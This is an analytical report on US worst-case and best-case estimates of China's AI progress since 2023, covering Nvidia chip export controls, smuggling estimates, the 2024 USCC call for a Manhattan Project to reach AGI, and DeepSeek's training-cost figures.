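# Worst-case estimates of China's AI progress in US policy debate since 2023

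## What is being estimated, by whom, and how a claim can be checked

Since 2023, American officials, congressional bodies, company heads and analysts have made many public estimates of China's progress in artificial intelligence. Some concern the ability of Chinese AI models from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Others concern the chips used to train those models, the factories that could make more chips, or the aims of the Chinese government. Politicians have used these estimates to argue for and against limits on chip sales, public spending on AI and rules for American AI companies. Many of the estimates are close to the most alarming that the evidence allows, and some are close to the most reassuring. Several are now old enough to compare with what happened.

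### What an estimate can be about

Outsiders can observe a model's ability more easily than anything else on that list. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An American laboratory can test such a model with its own questions, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. The results still give an incomplete picture, because a developer may keep a stronger model to itself and because scores depend on the choice of test. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) put Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, third in the world soon after its release in July 2026. That same month, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described estimates of the American lead that had shrunk from three years or more in late 2022 to months and then to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk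 of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow he did not think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

A country's stock of chips is only partly visible. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, publishes its sales, but smuggling has to be estimated from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and press investigations of diversion, the redirecting of legally sold chips to a buyer or country that may not receive them. Epoch AI had to guess what share of all diversion these cases represent, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. For the same confirmed cases, a 10% share implies eight times as much total diversion as an 80% share.

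Estimates of how many chips China can make are harder still to check. Satellite photographs show factory buildings, trade records show imported machinery, and engineers can take a finished chip apart. But outsiders rarely learn the yield, which is the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. An analyst who assumes a yield of 40% instead of 20% will estimate twice the output for the same factory.

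Claims about China's intentions are the hardest to check, because leaders deliberate mostly in secret and change their minds, even though their speeches, plans and budgets are public. Their actions provide some evidence but usually fit more than one explanation. In 2026, Beijing restricted imports of American chips that Chinese companies wanted, to reduce dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A government preparing for a race to build the most powerful AI might do that, but so might one that mainly wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

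### Worst case, median and upper end

A worst-case estimate is a figure or judgement set at or near the most threatening end of what the evidence allows. A median is the value that an estimator thinks the truth is as likely to be above as below. Many estimators also give a 90% interval, a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. They usually leave a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above, so the upper end is not a maximum.

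A headline can change depending on which of these numbers it uses. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is about a third of the country's total. At the upper end of its 90% interval, smuggled chips would account for most of the total, so anyone who quotes only that figure is giving a worst-case estimate and leaving out the rest of the range.

Planning for the worst case can be reasonable, because a government that overrates a rival wastes money, while one that underrates a rival may lose something it cannot get back. This justifies preparing for the high figure, but not presenting it as the most likely one. That error grows when an analyst multiplies several uncertain quantities, using a high value for each. Suppose a total is the product of three independent factors, each equally uncertain and following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If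 the analyst sets every factor at a level with a 1 in 20 chance of being too low, the product is much more extreme, with only about a 1 in 450 chance of being too low.

The practice has a Cold War history. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force and several politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In 1976, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside experts, Team B, reassess the agency's evidence on Soviet aims and weapons. The panel judged the agency too complacent, but several of the panel's own weapons forecasts later proved much too high.

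### Nvidia's chips and the H100-equivalent

Most of the chip claims concern two successive Nvidia generations, Hopper and Blackwell. The H100 is the standard Hopper chip, and the H200 adds more and faster memory. Nvidia made two other Hopper chips for China to comply with US export limits. The H800 kept the H100's processing speed but had slower links to other chips. The H20 is far slower, with about 14% of the H100's throughput, according to an estimate by the industry analyst Richard Windsor quoted in Mobile World Live. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips.

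A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power because chips differ in speed. Analysts therefore convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same processing speed. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many 8-bit calculations a chip performs per second. Its figures imply that an A100, one generation older than the H100, is worth about 0.3 H100e and a B200 about 2.5. A shipment of 100,000 chips might amount to 30,000 H100e if they were A100s, or 250,000 if they were B200s. China's legal H20 purchases before April 2025 cost almost $18 billion and came to only about 220,000 H100e.

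The H100e unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, though both matter in practice. An H200 counts the same as an H100, although it runs large models faster. The H20 has a low H100e rating, but *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reported American concern that its fast connections made it useful for supercomputers.

### The rules on chip sales to China

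The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, sets the export controls on these chips. It has changed them often, so a claim about "banned chips" makes sense only with a date.

- 7 October 2022: The bureau restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own, in the rule that *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) summarises. Nvidia answered with the H800.
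- 17 October 2023: The bureau tightened the limits on chips and chipmaking tools. Officials had found that the first rule still let China buy chips that could train models almost as well as the best, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The new limits covered the H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under them.
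- 9 April 2025: The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Officials applied the same requirement to the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD.
- July 2025: The Trump administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that H20 shipments could resume, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounted. Beijing then restricted H20 imports from its own side.
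- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China, a decision that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) cites as the origin of the next rule.
- 15 January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse a licence for the H200; they now judge each application separately. A seller must show, among other things, that American customers face no delay, that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, and that shipments to China and Macau stay at or below half of the product's shipments to US customers. Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify.
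- August 2026: The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.
- 17 November 2026: Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

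As of 5 December 2026, American rules still allow H200 sales to China case by case, but Beijing limits imports and Nvidia is shipping none. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes a separate rule from November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to put a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class sales into the annual defence bill, which has yet to pass.

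The numbers of H200 chips approved, shipped and delivered can also differ widely. Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would buy about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, the H100 price implied by Epoch AI's smuggling cases. Nvidia may have booked other sales in other quarters or not booked them yet, but this evidence doesn't justify adding 600,000 H200s to China's working stock.

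### Who makes the claims, and what they stand to gain

Two congressional bodies have produced some of the best-known warnings. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, formed in 2023, investigates and proposes legislation. Neither body sells anything, but both gain attention and support for their recommendations when the threat looks large. A high count of smuggled chips also gives the Select Committee grounds to criticise the Commerce Department's enforcement.

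The Commerce Department has reasons to favor both high and low estimates. A high smuggling figure can justify more money for enforcement, but it can also embarrass the officials in charge. A low count of H200s in China makes the decision to sell them look harmless. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended that decision in January 2026, arguing that controlled sales would, in the bureau's words, "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Three unnamed people later told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

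The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, is also part of the Commerce Department. The administration wants other countries to buy American models, so it benefits when CAISI finds that they are ahead. Finding that a Chinese model is capable and dangerous also strengthens the case for CAISI's own work. Outsiders can at least repeat many of its tests when the model is open-weight.

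American AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly with Chinese developers. A narrow lead helps them argue for tighter chip controls, quicker permits for data centres or lighter regulation at home, though they also want customers to believe their products are clearly better. Chinese developers have reason to understate how many chips they used, because a low count makes their engineers look ingenious and lets them avoid admitting that they used banned hardware.

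Nvidia's stake is the easiest to measure in dollars. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments after the April 2025 licence rule. The company benefits from low estimates of smuggling, which weaken the case for new controls, and from high estimates of Chinese chipmaking, which support the argument that a ban only gives the market to Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in a podcast quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The industry's technical claims need checking too. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed chip-tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry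 Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Think tanks and research institutes depend on influence, reputation and grants, and a striking number brings these faster than a dull one. Some give readers more to check. Epoch AI, for example, published its cases, assumptions and interval, and compared its result with estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

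### How to check a claim

If someone gains from a figure, that is a reason to examine the evidence for it more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the figure is true. To check a claim, a reader first establishes exactly what was claimed, by whom and when. The reader then looks at the evidence available at the time, to tell a sound judgement from a lucky guess, and finally compares the claim with later evidence from an independent source. Three officials who repeat a number from the same article count as one source.

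A claim has "held up" if later evidence agrees with its main point and its rough size. It has "held up in part" if, for example, the direction was right but the size was wrong. It has "failed" if later evidence contradicts the main point, and it is "undecided" if the evidence is consistent with the claim being either true or false. This report judges low estimates from the same date in the same way, because underestimating China's progress can mislead policymakers as badly as overestimating it.

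Kessler gave a low estimate of this kind on 14 July 2026, when he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). His bureau issued the licences, so he was in a position to know, but he also had a policy to defend. James's report of the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, published five weeks later, is consistent with his account. The claim held up for July, but it would have failed as a forecast for the autumn, since Nvidia had booked $2.4 billion of sales by late October.

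## The 2024 commission call for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI first

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual report. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The proposal gave official backing to the idea that the United States and China are racing for AGI. That idea depends partly on a judgement about Beijing's intentions.

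### What the commission asked for

The full recommendation is in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's chapter on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so a company takes a risk if it builds a data centre relying on a government order. A multiyear contract reduces that risk.

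The commission also wanted the defence secretary to give AI-related items a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement. The rating works through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Suppliers must put orders with the lower DO rating ahead of unrated ones, which include most commercial orders, and DX-rated orders ahead of everything else. They generally cannot refuse a rated order and must pass the rating on to their own suppliers. The Pentagon gave a DX rating to mine-resistant trucks in 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq, and later to the Columbia-class nuclear missile submarine.

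With a DX rating, an AI data centre could receive transformers, turbines or chips ahead of a customer who had ordered them months earlier. But the rules bind suppliers in the United States, and the commission noted that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Washington could require Nvidia to serve an American buyer first, but it could not order TSMC's factories in Taiwan to produce more.

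The commissioners named no budget, deadline or lead agency. They did not say how the government would keep an AGI under control, or who would own one that a contractor built. The comparison to the original Manhattan Project doesn't settle either question, because the Army ran that project and owned its factories.

### Aschenbrenner's and Helberg's arguments

The proposal makes sense only if AGI is near enough to race for and reaching it first brings an advantage that a rival cannot quickly erase. Its urgency comes from the further claim that Beijing is already racing.

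Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of online essays. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added roughly another threefold, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He extended the trend and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued that many copies of such a system could then do AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year or less, in which case a lead of only a few months could become a decisive military advantage.

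Aschenbrenner thought that China could compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He also predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to make extraordinary efforts if and when its leaders took AGI seriously, which they might not yet have done in 2024. Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in the subject, since he was setting up an investment firm focused on AGI.

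Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said "China is racing towards AGI" in a Reuters story that ThePrint carried. He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. He also called energy a major bottleneck and suggested faster permits for data centres. At the time he was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon.

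### The evidence in the report

The chapter offers no evidence that AGI is near. Its review of Chinese chips, computing power, models, data and military uses does not mention AGI, and the recommendation only defines the term. Forecasts were available, including one in *Artificial Intelligence* by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, that AGI could arrive "as soon as 2025-2027". The year 2025 passed without a system that meets the commission's definition. Progress since 2024 has made the claim that AGI is near look more reasonable, though it is still undecided. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, judged that AI able to build its own successors without human help was not yet possible but might be close.

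The commission also offered evidence that leadership in AI matters, though little of that evidence concerned AGI. It cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. That estimate covers what businesses might gain from using AI, and a country can use technology invented elsewhere. The military evidence concerned narrower systems. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had studied almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, and found 119 that appeared to be directly related to AI. Of these, 38% were for autonomous vehicles and 4% were for command and control.

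Aschenbrenner's argument about automated research is a better reason to expect a decisive advantage, but people still disagree about it. Rhodium Group writes that Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power. Jensen Huang and others expect self-improving AI to be one more step in ordinary development. The atomic bomb is mixed evidence that being first brings a decisive advantage. The United States built it first, but its monopoly lasted only four years, partly because Soviet spies had obtained the designs.

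The commission relied on general evidence of ambition to judge Beijing's intentions. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. State-led investment in chipmaking exceeded $150 billion over the decade to 2024. Chinese government departments also aimed to raise the nation's computing power from 197 to 300 exaflops (quintillion calculations per second) between 2023 and 2025. That rise of about half in two years doesn't suggest a crash programme. The commitments are large, but a government would also make them if it wanted better factories, stronger armed forces and less dependence on American chips.

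Some of the commission's findings suggest the opposite. It judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It also reported that Chinese regulators slowed their own developers. Companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gave "safe" answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that it would refuse to answer, about half of them political. A government that valued AGI above everything else would have good reason to relax such rules.

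The February 2024 hearing that the chapter drew on was also about AI in general. Helberg and Michael Wessel led it. CSET's testimony covered investment trends, the main institutions in China's commercial AI development, and the rules that governed them.

The commission could have cited better evidence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guard against the risks. The phrase can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI", an ordinary description of systems like ChatGPT. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2020 with state support, and its director, Zhu Songchun, openly works towards AGI. These facts establish official interest, but they don't show that the national government had made AGI its main goal or given it wartime priority.

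### Garrison Lovely's criticism

The journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique on the day the report came out. He called the evidence "threadbare" and pointed out that Helberg's remark had gone unchallenged in a short news story that far more people would read than the report. He compared the episode to the missile gap of the late 1950s. He objected that the commission had recommended a wartime effort without showing that Beijing was racing to build AGI, though he did not claim to know that it wasn't.

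He also listed mistakes that suggested nobody with technical knowledge had checked the draft. Most of his points are correct, although he made at least one mistake of his own.

| Lovely's point | What is in the report |
|---|---|
| AGI comes up only in the recommendations | Correct for the chapter's review of AI in China |
| The commission repeatedly wrote "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed | The error is real, but it occurs once in the review of AI. ChatGPT launched with a model called GPT-3.5 |
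| The commission called OpenAI "a closed model" | Correct. OpenAI is a company |
| The commission wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code" | Correct. Such models generate text and images; they don't turn algorithms into them |
| The definition of AGI is inconsistent | Correct. AGI is "as good as or better than" people in one half of the sentence and must "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task" in the other |
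| The report has 344 endnotes | Wrong. The chapter on emerging technologies alone has more than 550 |

The unclear definition matters most, because Congress could not have told when the programme had succeeded. A system as good as an average professional would meet the first half of the definition but not the second. The wording also varied, with MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) quoting a version in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The other mistakes, such as confusing ChatGPT with the model behind it, are embarrassing but have little bearing on whether the commission was right about Chinese strategy.

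Lovely's evidence about China was also thin in places. He relied heavily on the 2017 plan, which set a target of 1 trillion yuan for China's AI industry by 2030. He considered this normal industrial growth because market forecasts in 2024 already put the industry close to that size. But the plan also set a target ten times larger for related industries. More importantly, the State Council wrote it five years before ChatGPT. Many governments and companies changed their minds about AI after 2022, so the plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.

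### Could Beijing hide an AGI programme?

The commission's best defence is that a secret programme would leave little public trace. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built an enormous programme to make them, hidden behind a civilian organisation. Western governments learned its scale only when scientists began to defect in 1989. In a recent Chinese example, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. The team had finished it early that year, months before the public heard of it.

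An AGI programme might be easier to hide than a weapons factory because it would not need its own buildings. Training a system meant to become AGI requires the same chips, electricity and researchers as training a commercial chatbot. Officials could secretly instruct a company with publicly known data centres to do the work. Members of Congress may also have classified evidence. The commission's legal mandate provides for a classified report alongside the public one.

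Secrecy can explain why evidence of a Chinese AGI programme is missing, but it isn't evidence that the programme exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing has a secret AGI programme, and a 90% chance that such a programme would leave no public trace. If the analyst searches and finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 18%. That is still high enough to justify intelligence work and better security at American laboratories, but not to justify telling a reporter that China is racing.

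Secret work can also leave indirect signs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. China's leading AI companies still publish technical papers and release models, which is some evidence against a similar secret effort. However, a company could publish part of its work and hide the rest.

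Supporters of the proposal can argue that if AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, the United States should want it first, whatever China is doing or intends now. But an American crash programme could persuade Beijing to start its own. Chipmaking offers a precedent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that American restrictions had pushed Beijing into a much larger effort to make its own chips. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes this effort as "Manhattan Project-like". China's chip programme is much better documented than any Chinese programme for AGI.

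### What China has done since 2024

DeepSeek released its R1 model two months after the commission's report, and many Americans concluded that China was much closer than they had thought. The release provided evidence about China's ability but little about what its government wanted.

The State Council gave the clearest statement of government policy in August 2025, when it issued detailed instructions for "AI Plus", an initiative that Premier Li Qiang had announced the year before. The aim is to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The State Council wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government can meet those targets with capable, cheap models and does not need AGI.

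Chan testified that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI across the economy. He pointed to state support for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. These are a priority in China's latest five-year plan and a main target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Chan also compared AI companies' spending. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent roughly $80 billion in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan argued that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if computing power decided everything.

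The spending gap doesn't prove that Beijing isn't trying to reach AGI first, because a poorer competitor with fewer chips may be moving as fast as it can. Chan attributed part of China's emphasis on efficiency to its shortage of chips and capital. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia chips in 2026 are stronger evidence that it isn't racing. Leaders who expected AGI within a year or two would give up a lot by turning away fast chips to help Huawei. The limits make more sense if they expect a longer contest in which dependence on American suppliers is the greater danger.

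The heads of several Chinese companies do want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said in interviews that it is the company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and later that year he spoke of going beyond it to superintelligence. Such companies need government approval for public chatbots and receive various kinds of state help, so their aims cannot be fully separated from national policy. But American companies also pursue AGI with government support, and few people would take that as proof of a secret US government programme.

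William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of CSET argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that Beijing is seriously pursuing AGI by a different route. They described how Wuhan, with support from state institutions and Huawei, was putting AI into industry and public services on a large scale. They argued that systems which learn by acting in the real world might become generally intelligent without the ever-larger language models that American companies favour.

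Much of this disagreement is about what would lead to AGI. Chan regards factory robots as a sign that Beijing has other priorities, while Hannas and his colleagues count similar projects as part of its pursuit of AGI. "AI Plus" looks like a separate, more practical programme if AGI comes mainly from giant language models trained on vast numbers of chips, but it could be preparation for AGI if AGI requires experience of the physical world. Evidence that state institutes are paid to meet specific targets for general ability would support the CSET view, but the existence of robots that do one factory job well would not.

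The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in October 2023, also calls for AI to stay under human control at all times. The commission wrote in its chapter that Chinese officials had not publicly answered an American request in May 2024 to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. This was out of date when the report came out, because Xi and President Biden had affirmed in Lima three days earlier that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements are weak evidence about whether China is racing to AGI, though, because a government can want AGI before its rivals and still want to control it, and Washington endorsed the same principle on nuclear weapons.

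Some recent warnings from Congress describe a quite different Chinese strategy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that China was spreading open-weight models to make other countries depend on its technology. This claim is also alarming, but a country can pursue such a strategy with models that are slightly behind the best and much cheaper.

Helberg's claim has proved accurate if by "China" he meant some leading Chinese companies, which were trying to build AGI in 2024 and still are. If he meant a national crash programme, no published evidence supported the claim at the time, and most of the government's public actions since then better fit a policy of wide adoption and self-sufficiency. That version remains unresolved because a hidden programme is still possible.

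### What became of the proposal

Congress never created the programme. Both parties were keen to compete with China in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed two members of the commission, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, about their report. But Congress settled for a much smaller measure in the defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025, which required the Pentagon to form a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and what America's adversaries were doing with it.

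The White House took up parts of the idea. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, as Helberg had suggested. Helberg joined the administration that autumn as a senior State Department official for economic affairs.

The policy closest to the commission's proposal is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Energy Department must connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and use them to train scientific models and AI agents that can test hypotheses. The mission is meant to speed up discovery in fields such as energy, materials and biology. It has no mandate to acquire AGI, and it did not give AI companies the DX rating that the commission wanted. The order also could not provide new money,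 because only Congress can do that.

The commission moved on to other priorities. USCC's *Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) called for a single government body to enforce export controls and sanctions, combining offices from the Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments. The commission now applied its argument about the advantage of being first mainly to quantum computing. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commissioners wrote that whoever led in quantum technology and AI would "control the encryption of the digital economy". They asked Congress for a national quantum programme.

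Ngor Luong, who had testified for CSET at the 2024 hearing, later joined the commission's staff. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the commission's definition of AGI but focused on how China spreads its technology. Chinese companies release cheap open models, developers around the world adapt them, and this wide use helps the companies improve the next version. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong argued that this openness also strengthens Chinese industry, where factories and robots use the models.

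Schriver and Kuiken were chair and vice chair when the commission published its next report, on 18 November 2026. The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's attempt to control the whole "AI stack", from the silicon wafer to the finished model. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarised the main AI recommendations. The commission wants independent security checks and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up factory capacity or memory chips that American customers need, and neither measure depends on Beijing racing for AGI.

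## DeepSeek's R1 and the claim of 50,000 banned chips

On 20 January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, and anyone could download it for free. Some Americans concluded that export controls had failed, because a Chinese company had apparently caught up using a few million dollars' worth of computing on weakened chips. Others concluded that DeepSeek must have cheated and was hiding tens of thousands of banned chips. Both sides started from real figures but often left out the original qualifications.

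### The reaction in January 2025

By 27 January, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's download rankings, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The Express Tribune reported that Nvidia's shares fell 16.9% that day and the Nasdaq fell 3.1%. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any American company. Investors feared that if a laboratory could train a first-rate model on so few chips, Nvidia's customers would need fewer chips.

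The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's rise a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, quoted the remark alongside several experts who doubted the company's account. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American technology companies but welcomed faster and cheaper methods, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*.

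Little of this was new. DeepSeek had published its low training cost in December 2024 with V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, wrote in his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and should have drawn attention a month earlier. He found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling, because AI companies usually spend whatever they save through efficiency on training stronger models. He was right about spending, which kept rising.

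### Had the export controls failed?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared two days after the market fell. It argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers to use scarce computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's engineering offers some support for this. The H800 chips the company used pass data to one another at about half the H100's rate. Its engineers wrote software that moved data while the chips were still calculating, so the slow links caused little delay. They also set aside part of each chip's processing units to manage these transfers, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*.

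V3 and R1 were a poor test of the export controls in force when they were released. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) suggested that DeepSeek had bought its H800s before then. If so, the two models were evidence that the first version of the controls was too loose, which American officials had already concluded when they tightened it. The models revealed much less about what a company could do once its old chips were out of date.

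DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes the remark but also treats V3 as evidence that even very effective controls cannot completely stop Chinese models from improving. The two points are compatible because a chip shortage can slow a company without stopping it.

Amodei had argued for stricter controls a few weeks before R1, and he used the same events to argue for them again. He wrote that the rules were not designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. A smuggler might hide $1 billion of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide $10 billion and could hardly hide $100 billion. He expected the most powerful systems of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips, so he thought the controls would matter most at that scale. This is a reasonable argument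 about the future, but if it is right, R1 could not have been strong evidence against a policy he already supported.

### What the $5.576 million paid for

The famous cost figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) and assumed an H800 would rent for $2 an hour.

| Stage of training V3 | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
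|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which makes it a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so 2,788,000 chip-hours would take about 1,361 hours, or 57 days. The $2 hourly price is hypothetical, since DeepSeek did not rent the cluster from a cloud company. At $25,000 each, the chips would have cost about $51 million to buy, before any spending on networks, buildings or electricity.

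Ted Mortonson of the investment firm Baird told McKenna he doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s. The arithmetic suggests that it could. V3 has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which means that it contains many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, but only 37 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token:

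6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

To complete pre-training in the 2,664,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to average about 340 trillion calculations a second. That is roughly a sixth of an H800's maximum speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format DeepSeek used for much of the work, so the training can be explained without a hidden cluster.

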